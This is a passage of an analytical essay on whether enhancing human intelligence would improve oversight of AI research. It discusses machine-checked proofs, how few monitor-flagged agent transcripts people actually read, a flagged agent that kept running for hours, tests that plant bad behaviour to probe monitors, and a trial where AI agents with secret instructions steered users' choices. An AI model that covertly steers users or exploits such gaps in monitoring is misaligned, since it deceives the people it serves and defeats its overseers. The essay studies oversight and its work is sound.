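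People may not need to follow AI agents' reasoning when the research has a measurable target. In August Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in models. The agents' best method for reducing deception beat ideas from experienced human researchers on safety benchmarks. The paper limits its conclusions to faults that a benchmark or automated audit can measure, and somebody still has to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

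In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly thinks that people can evaluate much of alignment research about as well as they evaluate ordinary experimental science, but have more trouble with conceptual work, which is closer to philosophy. He is somewhat reassured that companies will face the same difficulty when they automate other kinds of research, so they have commercial reasons to solve it, though they may not do so soon enough.

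The claim that oversight will fail for lack of understanding is plausible for the final judgment that a powerful system is safe. It is much weaker for the many smaller questions with measurable answers, and it is false for one kind of work.

### A proof that nobody has to read

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reports that there were 10,000 agents. They took 88 hours and used about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), according to OpenAI's account, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person reading full time would take 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that much text.

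Nobody has to check OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof by hand. An AI model spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer program can check every step, and verifying it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can repeat the check. The checking program is far less capable than the AI agents and has no knowledge of fluids. It only confirms that each line follows from earlier ones.

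People still have to check that the agents proved the right statement. The official version of the problem lists four statements, and the agents proved the two in which the flow breaks down. Both allow an outside force to act on the fluid, so the proof doesn't settle what happens to a fluid without such a force. Noticing this requires some mathematics, but much less than checking the proof by hand.

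Alignment has nothing like this yet, because nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its developers" as a statement that a program could check. Some narrower questions are more promising, such as whether the software that confines an AI agent has a gap. Turning safety questions into checkable ones is hard research, and exceptional intelligence would probably help. If this research succeeded, a few brilliant people could make thousands of ordinary overseers more effective without making any of them smarter.

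### How much more would enhanced people understand?

Yudkowsky and Soares point to Einstein as evidence that a good enough mind can get things right with very little feedback. He worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, long before engineers put clocks in satellites and saw its effects. But in 1913 he published an earlier version with the wrong equations, and he defended it for about two years even though it gave the wrong figure for a known drift in Mercury's orbit. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because they want people who are better than Einstein at noticing such mistakes, but it does show how high their standard is.

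Bowkis and colleagues doubt that choosing and training better human judges would be enough, because "human judgement is fundamentally limited". They mean existing people, and nobody has data on anyone smarter. To illustrate roughly how much greater intelligence might help, suppose that every 15 IQ points double the odds that a person understands an argument, and that ordinary experts understand 1 percent of the arguments they need to judge. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes strong enhancement as a gain of 30 or 50 points. Fifty points would raise understanding from 1 to about 9 percent. Benson-Tilsen's more ambitious goal of seven standard deviations above average would raise it to 56 percent for experts who started at an IQ of 100, but most experts start well above that and would gain less.

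The doubling is a guess, but whatever the true figure, AI systems keep improving. If their arguments became harder fast enough to halve the odds every year, a gain of 50 points would offset a little over three years of progress. Models would also adapt to enhanced reviewers through training. They would make fewer errors, but the remaining errors would be the ones those reviewers miss.

Time is the larger obstacle. In a reply to a comment on his essay, Benson-Tilsen estimated that with $200 million to $1 billion, strong enhancement through reproductive technology might be technically possible in five to ten years. The first children would then reach adulthood around 2050. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies expect to hand over all of their AI research to AI agents in 2027 or 2028. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would provide the missing time and keep the arguments from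 getting harder while the children grew up.

Others hope to reach the same end by breaking hard questions into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until they reach a single disagreement that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with using this approach to decide whether a model is safe. Some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree, and nobody has a good way to combine answers that may share a mistake. But researchers can work on these problems now, and a solution would help overseers of ordinary intelligence.

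### Fifty transcripts out of 100,000

Better understanding helps only with material that somebody reads. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week. Other AI systems filter and summarize these, and people read about 50.

Reviewers read 50 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. If the filtering makes a dangerous transcript 100 times as likely to reach a person as the average flagged one, a person will see it only about 5 percent of the time. Reviewers would have to understand fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous transcripts they read before lack of understanding limited oversight more than lack of attention. Greater intelligence might help an engineer design a better filter, but it can't help a reviewer spot danger in the 99,950 transcripts that nobody reads.

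Even when a person promptly reviews an agent's behavior, stopping the agent can take a while. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The delay could have come from working out what the agent was doing or from deciding whether to stop it.

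Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has tested the automated monitors of both Anthropic and OpenAI by planting bad behavior in real transcripts. They have found no such public test of the human reviewers. Without one, nobody outside the companies can tell whether these reviewers fail for lack of understanding or for some other reason. Apollo has an interest in recommending more tests, but the recommendation is sound, because planting the same bad behavior for reviewers with different amounts of time and training would show whether time or training matters more.

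Skilled people can also show automation bias. In a study described by The Transmitter, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid, and the six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. Six is a small sample, but a more intelligent overseer evidently can't count on being harder to mislead. In a trial by Anthropic researchers, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, people's AI agents had secret instructions to favor one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway.

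### Is intelligence the bottleneck in alignment research?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes the idea that more intelligence would solve alignment. It addresses artificial intelligence rather than enhanced people, and challenges the hope that alignment research will speed up as AI systems become more capable, with most of the work done in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that progress depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers, not a shortage of intelligence, are the main obstacle to usefully automating the research.

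If this is right, it also counts against enhancement. An organization that can't make good use of 10,000 tireless AI researchers will probably waste much of the talent of 100 human geniuses. For example, hiring more reviewers at Anthropic and giving them authority to stop an agent are matters of budget and management.

The two explanations overlap, though. Institutions can't set up reliable checks for fuzzy tasks, because nobody knows what a reliable check would be. Gujarat's regulator could fix its audits by changing who paid the auditors only because engineers already knew how to measure smoke. So institutional capacity may be the bottleneck for checkable research, while conceptual research needs better ideas first.

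Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, since they would put enhanced researchers in an institution with well-designed incentives. They also think it is reasonable to worry that such a group might try to seize power. *HIA and X-risk part 2* adds that the first large group of enhanced people might form a close community. They could then make the same mistakes and be slow to point them out, while everyone else trusted them too much. As with the ten studies, ten enhanced overseers who had the same teachers and read the same books might give only as much protection as two or three independent ones.

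### Who gains more from extra intelligence?

Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could use enhancement, including people who build AI, because restricting it to the well-intentioned would be impractical and unfair. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he considers the possibility that enhancement would then help AI research more than it helps regulation.

Research on new kinds of AI depends heavily on difficult ideas, where intelligence helps most. Regulation depends more on time, legwork and persuasion, and most of the people who need convincing are already alive and would not be enhanced. If hard thinking took up 80 percent of the time in research and 20 percent in regulation, and enhanced people did it three times as fast, research would go about 2.1 times as fast and regulation only 15 percent faster.

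Benson-Tilsen calls the possible result regulatory escape and compares it to tax evasion and media piracy, in which people find ways around the rules faster than officials can block them. The danger is greatest for theoretical research, which people can do on ordinary computers. Officials can't easily detect such research, whereas they can find a large data center by its electricity use. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, because a world that halted AI development would have to keep it halted while raising a generation of people unusually able to restart it.

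He also suggests that alignment would gain less than other AI research. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can run an experiment, see whether it worked and combine the result with somebody else's. Alignment researchers learn less from experiments, and more of their ideas have to come one after another, so adding people helps less. A moderate increase in the number of fairly clever people might therefore speed up the dangerous research and do little for alignment, which needs a few extraordinary people.

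Benson-Tilsen had already answered part of this in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He says that if society steers its clever people into dangerous research, that is itself a hard problem, and solving it will probably take more brainpower. He says the same of improving people's values. He also thinks AI researchers would find it harder to ignore warnings if many obviously smarter people agreed that the work was dangerous.

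This reply shows that regulators could use more intelligence, but not that they would get it first or in time. A talented graduate today can earn far more at Anthropic than at the UK AI Security Institute, and an enhanced graduate would presumably have the same choice. Better pay for overseers would change that, so even the benefits of enhancement depend partly on incentives.

The benefits of enhancing human intelligence may also shift from AI research toward oversight. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised. If AI agents come to do nearly all of this research, one more brilliant employee will hardly speed it up, but one more brilliant person checking it might still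 help a great deal. This would only help if enhanced people arrived while humans still had some control over the process.

### Where the constraint goes after that

Suppose that enhancement, or a breakthrough in checking, raises understanding in the distracted office from 0.01 back to 0.8. The table shows the office after that repair and after each of two later ones.

| | Chance of stopping a problem | Weakest step |
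|---|---|---|
| Understanding at 0.01 | 0.09% | Understanding |
| Understanding restored to 0.8 | 7.2% | Attention |
| Attention then raised to 0.9 | 21.6% | Reporting |
| Reporting then raised to 0.9 | 38.9% | Action |

Restoring understanding makes the office 80 times as effective, but it still misses 93 percent of problems. Attention becomes the binding constraint again once understanding passes 0.3, so most of the effort spent raising understanding from 0.3 to 0.8 would do more good elsewhere. If the repairs came in the opposite order, the office would still end up stopping 38.9 percent of problems. But the work on attention and reporting would seem to have failed for years, because the office would stop only about one problem in 200 until somebody repaired understanding.

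Overseers who can't restore understanding can still refuse whatever nobody can explain to them. The organizers of the STOC conference already allow this when an author can't explain a proof. Refusing on these grounds requires overseers to recognize their confusion, which is usually easier than resolving it, but people can be confused without knowing it, as the alchemists were.

Under this rule, overseers who understood only one safe system in a hundred would refuse the other 99, and each refusal could cost a company billions of dollars. Companies would fight these refusals in court and in the press, so oversight would depend mainly on whether overseers had the legal power to refuse and the will to keep using it. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was voluntary, whereas this rule might force a company to hold back a safe model for years.
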